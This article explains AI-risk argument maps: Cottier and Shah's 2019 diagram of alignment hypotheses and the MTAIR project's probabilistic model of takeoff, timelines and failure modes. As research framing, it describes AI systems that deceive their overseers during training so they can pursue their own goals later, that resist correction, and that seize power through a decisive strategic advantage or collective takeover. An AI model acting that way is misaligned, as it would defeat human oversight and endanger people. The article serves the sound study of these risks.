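# Argument maps of AI risk: Cottier and Shah's diagram and the MTAIR project

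## Cottier and Shah's 2019 diagram of key hypotheses

Argument maps of AI risk are diagrams of the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. They show claims as boxes and the support or opposition between them as arrows, so a reader can trace a conclusion back to the claims that support it. The two main attempts to map this debate are a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published in August 2019 and the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, which a larger team published in 2021. Both groups wanted to help people who disagree about AI risk find the specific claim they disagree on.

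Such a point is usually called a crux. LessWrong's *Double Crux*, a reference page on a forum that hosts much of this debate, defines a crux as any fact that would change a person's overall conclusion if they came to believe differently about it. Suppose two people disagree about whether it is safe to swim in a lake because one believes there are crocodiles in it and the other believes there are none. If either would switch sides when persuaded about the crocodiles, the crocodiles are a double crux, meaning a crux for both of them. Arguing about the water temperature would not settle their disagreement. According to LessWrong, the Center for Applied Rationality originated a method for finding double cruxes in conversation. A map is an attempt to do some of that work before the conversation, by writing down the candidate cruxes.

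### Many reasons for one conclusion

By early 2019 the people who thought AI safety should be a priority held that view for different reasons. Richard Ngo noticed this at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) he separated six arguments, any of which a person can accept while rejecting the rest. According to the oldest, a superintelligent system will maximise some goal, nobody can write down human values precisely enough to serve as that goal, and the system will improve too quickly for anyone to correct it. Another, the "target loading problem", is that even developers who knew exactly what they wanted would not know how to make a system that tries to do it. In a third, slower scenario, AI systems built with familiar methods come to run the important companies and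 earn most of the money, and their decisions become too complex for people to correct. The other three arguments are that no human is fit to hold so much power, that AI could be deliberately misused or cause accidents, and that a change this large can be expected to deserve attention.

Ngo did not find this abundance reassuring. When a field changes its reasons but keeps its conclusion, it is fair to suspect motivated reasoning. The change can also have an innocent explanation. People who worried about nuclear weapons in the 1930s might have feared deliberate use, accidental use, a runaway chain reaction or political instability, and their overall concern would have been sound. Even so, Ngo judged that the AI safety community was "still confused about the very problem we are facing".

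Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* traced how the confusion arose. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide audience, assumed a discontinuity, meaning a sudden jump in AI capabilities well above the earlier trend. Much of the book's case depends on that assumption, because a jump would let one system gain a decisive lead over all others, leave no time for trial and error, and allow a system to hide bad goals until it was too strong to stop. By 2019 Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, two prominent researchers, were arguing that badly aligned AI could ruin the future without any jump. Other people worried about war or misuse. Adamczewski found it unclear which argument motivated whom, and a commenter under Ngo's post offered several explanations for the shift: newcomers had brought new views, people already in the field had changed their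 minds, or only the emphasis had changed.

Two researchers may both say that alignment is urgent, while one expects a single chance to get it right and the other expects years of visible, correctable failures. They will want different research done, but their agreement about urgency makes this difference harder to spot.

### What the diagram covers and how to read it

Cottier and Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, agreed with these calls for clarity but thought the reasons for favouring one argument over another were still missing. They published their diagram on 15 August 2019 with commentary on each hypothesis. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Shah was a PhD student, announced it in a short notice (2019).

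Cottier and Shah's subject was alignment, which they defined as getting an AI system to reliably do what an overseer intends, or at least to try to. They acknowledge that the meaning shifts between those two in different parts of the diagram. They chose ideas that connect closely to the problem of AI systems working against humans, and that someone had explained well enough for them to find plausible. They did not claim to be exhaustive, and they left out premises that seemed important but uncontroversial within the field. These include orthogonality (the thesis that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal), the claim that human values are too complex to state simply, and the claim that hard optimisation of a flawed measure tends to exploit its flaws. The omission makes sense for a map of disputes among alignment researchers, but it narrows the audience, because an outsider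 who rejects orthogonality will not find that key disagreement with the field in the diagram.

Each hypothesis is a question in a box, such as "Mesa-optimisation?". Other boxes hold scenarios, arguments, catastrophic problems and approaches to research. A reader answers a question by following an arrow marked Yes, No or Defer. Defer is for readers who think the question is too unclear to answer yet. Some arrows have brief reasoning beside them, and Cottier and Shah tell readers not to follow an arrow blindly if they disagree with its reasoning. The forum user Gyrodiot, in *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography*, a list of mapping work from April 2020, described the links as a mixture including support, conditional support and entailment. Cottier and Shah more cautiously describe the arrows as flows of evidence or "soft relations", and say that a chain of them is not a proof.

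The Yes and No labels can also mislead. A reader of Adamczewski had the impression that many people who act on the discontinuity arguments think a discontinuity is less than 50% likely, but prepare for it because the stakes are high. Such a person would answer "probably not" at the box but act as if the answer were Yes, and the diagram has no numbers to express this.

### The fifteen hypotheses

Seven of the fifteen hypotheses concern agency. The central one, *Agentive AGI?*, is about whether the first AGI will be best modelled as a unitary, unbounded, goal-directed agent. Cottier and Shah define AGI, artificial general intelligence, as any system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks, whether or not it is an agent. They concede that goal-directed behaviour has no formal definition, but describe it as carrying over to new circumstances and involving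 the acquisition of power and resources. Whether people would build such an agent on purpose depends partly on whether agents have a worthwhile advantage over other very capable systems (*Incentive for agentive AGI?*). *Modularity over integration?* is about whether a collection of separate AI systems outperforms one integrated system. AI in 2019 lacked broad abilities, persistence and long-term goals across domains, and *Current AI R&D extrapolates to AI services?* is about whether this will continue as AI research itself becomes automated.

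Agents might also appear without anyone planning them (*Incidental agentive AGI?*). *Convergent rationality?* is the idea that any sufficiently capable system ends up reasoning like a rational agent to achieve its objective. David Krueger had only recently named this assumption, which Cottier and Shah thought was common and poorly worked out. In mesa-optimisation, training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may not be the goal it was trained for. The standard example is natural selection, which optimised for reproductive fitness and produced humans, who pursue pleasure and much else even when doing so does not increase their fitness.

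Three hypotheses are about the speed of progress. Cottier and Shah separate *Discontinuity to AGI?* from *Discontinuity from AGI?* because a jump that produces the first human-level agent and a jump that follows it have different causes and require different plans. A new algorithm, a new architecture or a large increase in resources could cause the first jump. The second would most likely come from a system improving itself, so *Recursive self improvement?* concerns whether one self-improving system is more likely than automation spread across the research world. Cottier and Shah wrote in 2019 that a large part of the community still believed in some form of discontinuity, but that the share had apparently fallen. They could not tell whether people had changed their minds or new people had joined.

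The answers to *ML scales to AGI?* and *Deep insights needed?* both affect what an alignment researcher should study. If the machine learning methods of 2019 did not scale to human level, much of the safety work on those methods could be irrelevant. Proponents of that work acknowledged this risk and thought it worth taking. But someone who believes that machine learning will scale can still think that alignment needs a far deeper understanding of intelligence, and so have a reason to choose foundational research.

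The hypothesis *Broad basin for corrigibility?* is that a corrigible system, one that helps its overseers correct it or at least does not resist, would tend to repair its own misalignment. It would try to learn more about what the overseer wants and ensure that any subsystems it built were also aligned, so small errors would shrink over time and only a large one would push it out of the "basin". Supporters accept that the idea needs more theory, but how much more is a main point of dispute. At the practical extreme, researchers run experiments and fix errors as they go, which requires that no discontinuity cuts the process short. At the theoretical extreme, they first need a new mathematical theory of preferences.

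The last two hypotheses are about how failure could happen. *Inconspicuous failure?* is the hypothesis that a concrete, catastrophic failure would be overwhelmingly hard to recognise or anticipate. *Creeping failure?* is the hypothesis that small problems could pile up as AI gains influence. People could see these problems coming and have time to think about them, but the economic gain might outweigh the harm at each step, until society depends on a complex system that can collapse or drift away from human values.

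### One route, from modularity to a research strategy

One path through the diagram, for example, runs from *Modularity over integration?* to a choice between two research strategies.

The argument for modularity is that specialisation is useful. Humans can learn almost anything, yet nearly everyone in a modern economy specialises. The drawbacks of modular systems are the overhead of sharing information and principal-agent problems, which arise when one party acts on another's behalf with interests or knowledge of its own. Those who favour integration cite the success of end-to-end learning, in which one system learns a whole task from input to output, and human minds, which seem more integrated than modular. They can also reply to the economic example that people may specialise only because their brains are small.

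A Yes here favours comprehensive AI services (CAIS), which Drexler (2019) proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler observed that studies of superintelligence usually assume something like a mind inside a rational agent, an abstraction first developed as an idealised model of human decision makers. In CAIS, developers instead build many task-oriented systems step by step, and the collection reaches general, even superintelligent, ability without forming a single agent with particular goals. A No makes CAIS less likely, since the best system would then be a single integrated one, though that system would not necessarily be an agent.

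Whether AGI will be agentive depends in part on *Incentive for agentive AGI?*. People who answer Yes argue that agents would be significantly more efficient, that humans find agents easier to think about, or that some developers will want to build a human-like agent for its own sake. Someone who expects something like CAIS can also answer Yes, because a world full of AI services might still reward whoever builds an agent. People who answer No may accept that agents would be more efficient but argue that they are too risky or too difficult to build, so developers would do better to settle for services. Someone who sees no incentive may still expect agents to arise by accident, for example through mesa-optimisation.

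The answer to *Agentive AGI?* has large consequences. A Yes leads to the problem that Cottier and Shah label "Incorrigible goal-directed superintelligence", and to the case for what they call near proof-level assurance of alignment, meaning confidence close to that of a mathematical proof before anyone runs the system. Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review* gives the traditional reasoning, that agents optimise so strongly that they produce extreme outcomes normal engineering cannot handle. If the answer is No, CAIS may come about instead, and there is much less reason to treat alignment as a problem that allows no mistakes. Some people choose Defer because they find agency too vague a concept to support either answer.

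The next question on the route is *Inconspicuous failure?*, and Cottier and Shah think its answer depends heavily on the answer to the previous question. If the system is a goal-directed agent, any safeguard short of near-proof may fail, because an agent blocked on one path takes the nearest open one. It may also have reason to deceive its overseers until it can act freely. A Yes therefore supports near proof-level assurance, a position Cottier and Shah associate most with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley. If developers can avoid building that kind of AI, they are more likely to notice failures in time, and the strategy "Use feedback loops to correct course as we go" becomes reasonable.

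Other boxes can also change which strategy a person favours. Someone who expects agents may still favour feedback loops if they believe in a broad basin for corrigibility and expect progress without sudden jumps. Someone who doubts the basin will probably lean towards near-proof. Two researchers who disagree about strategy can therefore check a handful of hypotheses for the source of their disagreement. The least reliable of these is *Agentive AGI?*. Cottier and Shah call it a strong crux and say in the same comment that the debate needs clearer notions of agency and goal-directedness. If one researcher answers Yes and another No because they mean different things by "agent", agreeing on a definition may not resolve their disagreement about strategy.

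### Readers' objections

Some objections were about particular arrows. One reader could not see why an arrow ran from *Agentive AGI?* to "Humans economically outcompeted" when the explanation seemed to point to "Target loading fails". The author who replied, a few months after the post, had not written down the reason in detail and could only reconstruct it. The reconstructed reason was that AI systems that outcompete humans are in some sense optimising against them, and goal-directedness makes that worse. There was already an arrow to "Target loading fails" from *Incidental agentive AGI?*, and the author thought the extra link defensible but too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". The answer is reasonable, but it means readers cannot tell whether the authors saw no connection where an arrow is missing or left out a weak one to limit clutter.

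Another reader asked why the diagram left out timelines, meaning estimates of when AGI will arrive. Several hypotheses are relevant to timelines but do not settle them, and timelines affect strategy. A researcher who expects AGI soon might work on current machine learning methods because a near-proof would take too long, even if every answer on the map favoured near-proof. Cottier and Shah had not tried to account fully for timelines. They had chosen the scope by personal interest as well as importance, and had not designed the diagram to tell people what to work on. They knew of others preparing more detailed work on timelines and paths to AGI.

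The sharpest criticism in the comments on the post came from a reader who objected that everything in the diagram was technical. It covered accidents but left out misuse and structural risks such as AI making nuclear war more likely. Cottier and Shah agreed that those subjects deserved similar work but thought too little had been written about them to map. The reader accepted that less had been written and suggested this was because people often write "AI x-risk" (existential risk) when they mean only accidents, so others never learn about the other categories.

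The same reader pointed out that the diagram omitted a question within its scope, which was whether AI developers will be careful by default. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, Shah expected researchers to correct safety problems rather than hack around them and redeploy, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. The reader had the impression that many people at MIRI expected superficial patches instead. Others hold that an institution bears only part of the harm of extinction and will therefore take too little care. The technical hypotheses cover how far developers could correct course but not whether they would, so two people could agree on all fifteen answers and still disagree about relying on feedback loops. Cottier and Shah accepted that this "seems like a real crux" and mentioned that people they knew were building larger models. MTAIR became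 the diagram's main successor.

In the discussion under *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography*, Gyrodiot credited the diagram with showing which questions are controversial and which debates feed into others. Gyrodiot also wanted a map to show whether two scenarios exclude each other and which result would make a line of research pointless, but found this much harder to learn from the diagram. Gyrodiot thought a reader could work it out from the diagram, the commentary and the linked references together, but not conveniently.

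In October 2021 a reader who had begun using the diagram as a rubric for analysing technology companies started numbering and renaming its boxes to make them easier to cite, and found several problems. *Creeping failure?* and *Inconspicuous failure?* overlap a good deal but were far apart. No arrow ran from *ML scales to AGI?* to "Many powerful AIs", though the link seemed obvious. The only arrow out of the CAIS box led to "Context for AGI more secure". None led to "Use feedback loops to correct course as we go", although a world with many good tools should find it easier to correct its course. The authors come close to making this last connection in their written commentary, where they say under *Inconspicuous failure?* that avoiding agentive AI would make feedback loops more workable. The reader guessed that the software had made the diagram difficult to revise and check; the authors had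 used Google Drawings.

The reader then began to rebuild the diagram in a belief network program. In a belief network, each box has a probability that depends on the boxes feeding into it, so changing one belief updates the others. The network needs a probability for every combination of inputs, which the diagram's "soft relation" arrows do not provide. Before going further, the reader asked whether anyone still used the diagram and whether a newer version existed.

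## The MTAIR map and how it is built

By October 2021 the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander, was publishing a newer version in instalments. Englander worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which paid for the project's first year, while members from outside the laboratory volunteered. When that money ended, the outside members carried on. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford paid Eth, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, supported the others. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) list of grants includes $80,000 for Manheim to build understanding of "the structure of risks from AI". Ben Cottier joined the team, and Rohin Shah commented on its work.

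Manheim's index page for the series, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (28 July 2021), lists eight posts. The first seven introduce the map and explain its parts. The last, *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, is about eliciting judgements from experts, which the team had so far tried only internally. A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (19 June 2022), covers the parts of the map in the same order. Its seven authors are listed alphabetically as Clarke, Cottier, Englander, Eth, Manheim, Martin and Rice.

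### Nodes, modules and arrows

The team built the map in Analytica, a commercial program for decision models, because it wanted a diagram that could eventually calculate probabilities. An oval or rounded box is a variable node, which stands for a hypothesis, a crux or a quantity such as the cost of computing power. A box with a bold outline is a module, which opens to show more nodes and sometimes more modules. Small squares combine answers with AND, OR or NOT. Some claims matter in several places, so the team also used alias nodes, which are copies that link back to the original.

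An arrow from A to B means that information about A changes the probability of B, whether or not A causes B. For example, an arrow runs from the date when advanced AI arrives to the number of breakthroughs still needed to build it. A future date cannot make research easy, but someone who learned that the date was close would have reason to think few breakthroughs remained. The team warns readers that this logic may feel backwards.

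The arrows never form a loop, so the map is a directed acyclic graph and the software can work out each node from the nodes before it. (Analytica draws some double-headed arrows between modules, but only because one module contains an alias from the other.) But many processes in AI development are circular. Better AI could enlarge the economy, which could then pay for better AI. Hardware spending and hardware prices also affect each other. The team admits that the model handles such feedback poorly and leaves both of these loops out. The model does include the most famous loop in the debate, AI that improves AI, but only by putting the whole process inside one node and estimating whether it would become a runaway process.

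### From inputs to failure modes

The left side of the top-level diagram shows the inputs, which are neuroscience, hardware, progress in AI itself, a possible race between developers, and a module of analogies and general beliefs about intelligence. These lead to estimates of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive and what kind it will be. HLMI means machines that can, individually or together, do almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do, or learn them quickly. The team preferred this term to "artificial general intelligence" because many people think the older term implies assumptions about the nature of intelligence.

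The modules in the middle of the diagram cover mesa-optimisation and takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Safety research, shown along the top, can lower the chance that HLMI is incorrigible. The bottom right shows the conditions for failure and the failure modes, which are the main outputs.

The introduction to the series gives this chain of disputes as an example. Whether HLMI is an agent affects whether it will try to modify itself or design successors. Whether it could succeed affects the chance of a very fast takeoff, which in turn affects the chance of catastrophe. But the module on whether HLMI will be a utility-maximising agent was unfinished when the posts came out, and none of them covers it. In 2021, the larger map was therefore still incomplete at *Agentive AGI?*, Cottier and Shah's strong crux.

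### Two routes to an intelligence explosion

Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth explain the takeoff modules in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021). They use four outputs to describe a takeoff: whether there is an intelligence explosion, whether there is a discontinuity without self-improvement, how fast the economy grows once HLMI has matured, and whether HLMI capabilities are spread across many comparable systems or concentrated in a few.

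In an intelligence explosion, HLMI speeds up AI progress so much that the rate of progress becomes almost vertical over a large range. The software route starts with HLMI doing AI research. Better AI does better research, which produces still better AI. Martin and Eth assume that this becomes explosive if three conditions all hold:

1. Further improvements in intelligence do not become harder at a rapidly growing rate, meaning exponentially or faster.
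2. No ceiling on intelligence, or on what intelligence can achieve in practice, lies just above the human level.
3. The main limit on further improvement is the intelligence already available, and not some physical process that nobody can speed up.

The resulting growth is roughly hyperbolic, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes equally long. For example, if the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Real growth would reach physical limits before then, but it could go very far first.

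One person may reject the software route because they think good research ideas become exponentially harder to find, and another because they think physical experiments will always take months. Evidence that changes one person's mind may be irrelevant to the other. Martin and Eth call the physical bottleneck a significant crux and concede that their node for it needs more internal detail, since many different processes could be the bottleneck.

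In the hardware route, HLMI designs better chips, which let more copies of HLMI run, and the extra copies design chips faster still. No single system has to become more intelligent. For this loop to explode, hardware progress has to increase with the number of researchers, must not become steeply harder, and must have plenty of room left. Martin and Eth point out a case that the map omits, in which neither software nor hardware would explode alone but each keeps speeding up the other until both do.

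Either route could begin when HLMI arrives or after a period of slower growth. The type of HLMI that comes first does not matter in the model. If the first type cannot set off an explosion but another can, Martin and Eth assume that somebody will eventually build the other.

### Jumps without self-improvement

Martin and Eth distinguish a discontinuity (a sudden jump) from an intelligence explosion (accelerating self-improvement) because either can happen without the other.

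If hardware is the last thing developers need for HLMI, there will be a jump only if AI with slightly too little computing power is much less capable than HLMI. If software comes last, the final step might be a "missing gear" that makes everything else work. For example, a computer emulation of a human brain that is 99% complete presumably has far less than 99% of the brain's abilities. Even without a missing gear, the last step could be large if few breakthroughs remain. Martin and Eth tentatively define "few" as at most two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs, and a "huge number" as more than ten paradigms and a hundred breakthroughs. They based this scale on the history of AI, in which they count three major paradigms and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs. They had not settled what makes a breakthrough fundamental, so two users of the map could count differently.

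The first HLMI might also jump far past the human level. It could simply overshoot or benefit from a hardware overhang, a surplus of computing power that lets its owners copy it cheaply or run it very fast. An overhang makes a jump larger when something else has caused one, but it is not enough by itself, because developers could use up the surplus gradually on the way to HLMI.

A deeper problem with the module is that Martin and Eth measure intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as roughly one variable, though they admit these can diverge. In their cartoonish example, ten times more computing power takes a language model from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on some test, which may be exactly on trend. But if the smaller model can plan a day ahead and the larger one a year ahead, the larger one might run companies while the smaller one writes news articles. Someone measuring usefulness would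 then see a huge discontinuity where someone measuring accuracy sees none, so they would give opposite answers at the same node while agreeing on every fact.

### Four positions on takeoff

Martin and Eth use the outputs to place the publicly stated views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI; Robin Hanson, an economist; Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had argued that AI could ruin the future without a sudden jump; and an unnamed sceptic. The placements are Martin and Eth's interpretation of those views.

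| Output | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity without self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Takeoff speed | Roughly hyperbolic, with no significant doublings on the way | Roughly hyperbolic, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Economy doubles every few weeks to months | Economy doubles over years or longer |
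| HLMI spread among many systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an explosion, but they disagree about the discontinuity, about whether many systems will share HLMI's capabilities, and about whether the economy will complete any slower doublings before growth becomes extreme. Yudkowsky disagrees with both Hanson and the sceptic on all four outputs. Christiano disagrees with both of them about the explosion and speed. Hanson and the sceptic disagree only about speed.

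Readers can trace a disagreement about these outputs back along the arrows that lead into them. If Christiano and Hanson disagree about whether there will be an explosion, they should also disagree about at least one condition on the software or hardware route. When there is no explosion, the model estimates the new growth rate largely from the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, which by themselves would suggest that the economy will double every few days or weeks. It then adjusts the estimate for how hard it is to improve intelligence. Hanson and the sceptic could therefore disagree about how much weight to give those precedents or about how hard further improvement will be.

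Yudkowsky's disagreements with Christiano are linked. If there is a discontinuity, one project will presumably reach it first, so the map has an arrow from the discontinuity to the concentration of HLMI. High fixed costs, secrecy and large gains from extra hardware also favour a few leaders, while easy imitation and trade in improvements help the projects behind them. A fast takeoff tends to help leaders too, but progress could accelerate equally for everyone, so Christiano can consistently expect both an intelligence explosion and many comparable systems.

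### Mesa-optimisation and safety research

The mesa-optimisation module covers a failure inside the trained system. The failure requires that HLMI contain a mesa-optimiser whose goal matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere, that the mismatch be dangerous, and that the overseers fail to stop deployment. Cottier, who wrote the post on this module, gives the example of an algorithm trained to escape mazes. Every door in the training mazes is red, including the exit. The algorithm may learn to search very efficiently for red doors, and then use that skill to reach the wrong place in a new maze.

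The question *Broad basin for corrigibility?* appears again in this module. A broad basin raises the chance that a system with a slightly wrong goal becomes safe before it does irreversible harm. Deception lowers that chance. A deceptive system would behave well in training so that it could pursue its own goal later, much as a new employee might work hard only until the trial period ends. Overseers could then learn little from good behaviour. Cottier mostly followed the researchers who introduced mesa-optimisation, and did not explicitly model the replies to them.

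The safety research modules are less developed. The most detailed one covers iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal to build an aligned system by having a person work with copies of an AI and training a new AI to imitate the group. In the model, this succeeds only if the research finishes before HLMI arrives, the method can compete with less safe ones, and its training objective is right. The MTAIR team was unsure how to represent partial success. Research on transparency, which tries to show what happens inside a trained system, did not fit well into the separate boxes because it could help several other approaches. The team could not find agreement even on what the dispute over MIRI's foundational research was about, and used a simple placeholder for it.

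### Catastrophe with a decisive advantage

In the MTAIR map, *Misaligned HLMI* occurs if HLMI arises, people cannot correct its course as they go, and nobody finds a way to align it beforehand. The last two conditions resemble the failure of Cottier and Shah's two strategies, feedback loops and near proof-level assurance. In MTAIR, either correcting course or aligning HLMI beforehand is enough to prevent misalignment.

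Takeoff speed matters mainly for correcting course. If HLMI is incorrigible, overseers have to notice dangerous behaviour and stop it, and a fast takeoff gives them less time. They may also get help if systems close to HLMI can advance safety research faster than they advance capabilities. Aligning HLMI beforehand depends less on speed, since that work comes before the takeoff.

One way misalignment can lead to catastrophe in the MTAIR model is through a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a lead so large that its holder could overcome all opposition. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), an earlier risk model, quotes Bostrom's definition of advantages "sufficient to enable it [the AI] to achieve complete world domination". That model starts from a "seed AI" that improves itself, takes off and eventually gains such an advantage. MTAIR includes several routes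 to a DSA. The first HLMI might gain one before it has competitors, a single HLMI might pull ahead of existing rivals, or several might form a coalition. Governments, laws, norms and other AI systems could prevent any of these.

The leading project must also choose to use its advantage, and its aims must be bad enough to cause an existential catastrophe. A misaligned HLMI might seek power for its own goal, or an obedient HLMI might seize power for owners whose goals are terrible. The second case adds deliberate misuse to the map, which one critic had said was missing from the 2019 diagram.

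Nobody knows how large a lead would have to be, so the team included an "economic takeover" test. It assumes that a project outgrows everyone else, without seizing anything or attacking anyone, until it produces more than half of world output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project produces 0.1% of world output when it reaches HLMI, then doubles its output every month while the rest of the world's output stays constant. It produces about a third of the total after nine months and slightly more than half after ten. The project therefore passes the test only if its lead over its rivals is longer than those ten months. If they catch up after six, it still has only about 6% of world output.

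A project that started with ten times as much, 1% of world output, would still need between six and seven months. The growth rate makes a bigger difference. If the project doubled once a year, the ten months would become ten years, and it would have to stay ahead throughout. The gap between Hanson's weeks or months and the sceptic's years therefore matters a great deal.

Half of world output may be far more than a project needs. Hitler first took over Germany mostly by manipulating its political system, and Napoleon built the Grande Armée during the conquest of Europe, not before it. People have also gained control of companies with borrowed money. The team therefore treats the economic test as a lower bound on the probability of a DSA, and uses another node to allow for manipulation, new technology and the seizure of resources. It keeps a very wide range of uncertainty because these historical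 comparisons may not carry over to AI, in which case a project might need a large share of the world's resources.

### Loss of control without one

The remaining failure modes require that no project or coalition achieves a DSA. In a *slow-rolling catastrophe*, many HLMI systems pursue measures that only approximate what people want, and the gap grows until civilisation is irreversibly off course. In a *correlated automation failure*, misaligned systems seek influence and collectively take power from people. Both outcomes probably require a society that depends on AI, because otherwise people could switch the systems off or recover after a collapse.

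In *Extreme Moloch*, HLMI helps people and groups get what they want, but they compete so hard that they destroy most of what they value. The name comes from *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off. This scenario requires neither misalignment nor dependence, and solving the technical problem of alignment would not prevent it. Someone who thinks it is the most likely failure therefore has reason to work on something else.

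The team says that this part of the map is more binary than it should be, because real outcomes would differ by degree and have less clear-cut causes. It also leaves out temporary loss of control, so someone who expects warning failures followed by recovery cannot express that view. It cannot represent a world with some aligned and some misaligned HLMI systems either. This matters most to people who expect many competing systems, since they may be counting on the aligned ones to restrain the rest.

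## MTAIR's attempt to put numbers on the map

The MTAIR team planned for experts, or users testing their own views, to assign probabilities to the nodes where the arrows begin. The software would then calculate the probability of each failure mode using Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer picks a random value for every uncertain input, choosing likelier values more often, and follows the arrows to an outcome. If 800 of 10,000 runs end in catastrophe, the estimated probability is 8%. A user can then change one input and see how much the estimate changes. If it barely changes, that input is not a crux for that user, even if people argue about it a lot.

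Nobody has statistics for most of the inputs, so the team tried to estimate them from indirect evidence, as in the modules on analogies and on paths to HLMI.

### Turning analogies into odds

Much of the takeoff debate depends on how hard it will be to improve intelligence further once HLMI exists. Nobody can observe this yet, so people argue by analogy, and the team sorted the analogies into five areas.

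The first is evolution. Intelligence rose quickly in the human line after it split from that of chimpanzees. If selection for intelligence was about as strong as before, this suggests that intelligence did not become much harder to improve near the human level. The fast rise is only weak evidence for that if selection had become far stronger.

The evidence from the brain includes the small size of the human genome, which suggests a simple design, and signs that the neocortex uses one general algorithm throughout. For instance, when researchers redirected nerves from ferrets' eyes into the hearing pathway, neurons there began processing visual input. But different regions of the neocortex have different functions, and they are in the same places from person to person.

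Eliezer Yudkowsky cites the scientific method as an example from human culture of an organisational idea that suddenly gave people much more control over nature. The team points out that AI systems might absorb such gains well before they reach HLMI, so there would be no sudden jump when they reach it. The team also draws on the "bitter lesson" from the history of AI, the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge.

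The last area is machine learning. Some people took GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could write a working app from a short prompt, as a sign that improvements come easily. Robin Hanson argued that if the field advanced in leaps, a few breakthrough papers would receive an unusually large share of its citations.

The team used a naive Bayes classifier to combine these claims. For each claim, a user estimates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the claim would be if improvements were easy than if they were hard. The classifier multiplies the user's starting odds by each ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user starts at even odds and chooses ratios of 2 for machine learning, 1.5 for the history of AI and 1.2 for evolution. The odds that improvements are easy become 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.6 to 1, or about 78%.

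The method is naive because it assumes that the claims are independent once we know whether improvements are easy or hard. These claims probably are not, since the success of GPT-3 both supports the claim about machine learning and is a recent instance of the bitter lesson. If the history of AI adds nothing beyond what the user has already counted under machine learning, the odds should be 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 to 1, or about 71%. The error grows with the number of claims. Ten claims with a ratio of 1.5 each give odds of about 58 to 1, or 98%, but if they restate only two independent pieces of evidence, the right figure is 69%.

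One clear advantage of the classifier is that it separates the truth of a claim from its relevance. Specialists can study whether intelligence accelerated in our ancestors, but how much that matters for machines is much less certain, since language came late in human evolution and early in the development of AI. Two people who agree about the acceleration but choose different ratios can now see that they disagree about its relevance.

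The module's other two outputs do not depend on the classifier. They cover the ceiling and the bottleneck that could stop the software route to an intelligence explosion. AI researcher François Chollet argues that all intelligence is specialised for particular situations, so there may be no general scale of intelligence for a machine to move up. Someone who agrees with him can accept every analogy above and still reject an intelligence explosion.

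### Estimating when HLMI arrives

The timing module has seven paths to HLMI: evolutionary algorithms, ordinary progress in deep learning, hybrids of statistical and symbolic AI, approaches that rely on cognitive science, emulation or simulation of a brain, chips and programs based on the brain's low-level design, and a category for anything else. A path succeeds once developers have both the software and the hardware it needs, and HLMI arrives when the first path succeeds.

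The model calculates how much computing power a project could afford in a given year by dividing the project's budget by the price of computing. The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project as of 2021 and may keep growing at the recent steep rate for some years before slowing to the growth rate of the world economy. A large government project would raise the budget to about 1% of the richest country's output, roughly the scale of the Apollo programme. The price of computing falls until the current type of chip reaches its limits, and then falls at a new, uncertain rate.

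How much computing power HLMI needs is harder to say. The team used five "anchors", four of which it adapted from a draft report on AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra:

- the computation that evolution "used" from the first nervous systems to humans;
- the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, raised to allow for what evolution had already built in;
- the cost of training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has information;
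- the cost of training a network whose size matches the computing power of the brain;
- an extrapolation of how the abilities of deep learning systems grow with computing power.

The anchors are rough guides, and the MTAIR team planned to give each one a range spanning several orders of magnitude. Cotra treated the evolutionary figure as something like an upper bound, but the team wanted a best guess, so it divided the figure by a speedup factor. Engineers could work faster than evolution by using smaller populations, selecting harder for intelligence, and stopping each simulated animal after a short test.

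The team noticed two biases in this design. The model takes the earliest date among seven paths, which tends to be one that was estimated too early. But each path's date is the later of the dates for its two requirements, which tends to be one that was estimated too late. The team did not know which bias was larger and corrected for neither.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that developers will meet every requirement in 2050, and that each estimate is equally likely to be ten years early or ten years late. If all the errors are independent, the forecast for HLMI averages about 2043, because at least one of the seven paths will probably look ready in 2040. If all seven paths share one hardware estimate, the average is almost exactly 2050. The model's actual paths use the same anchors in different mixtures, so it falls between these two cases.

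The team averaged the result of this calculation with forecasts from past trends and from the history of other technologies, using weights that the user can change. A further adjustment makes very early dates less likely for people who think that AI would already be causing more disruption if HLMI were close.

### Learning what experts mean before asking for numbers

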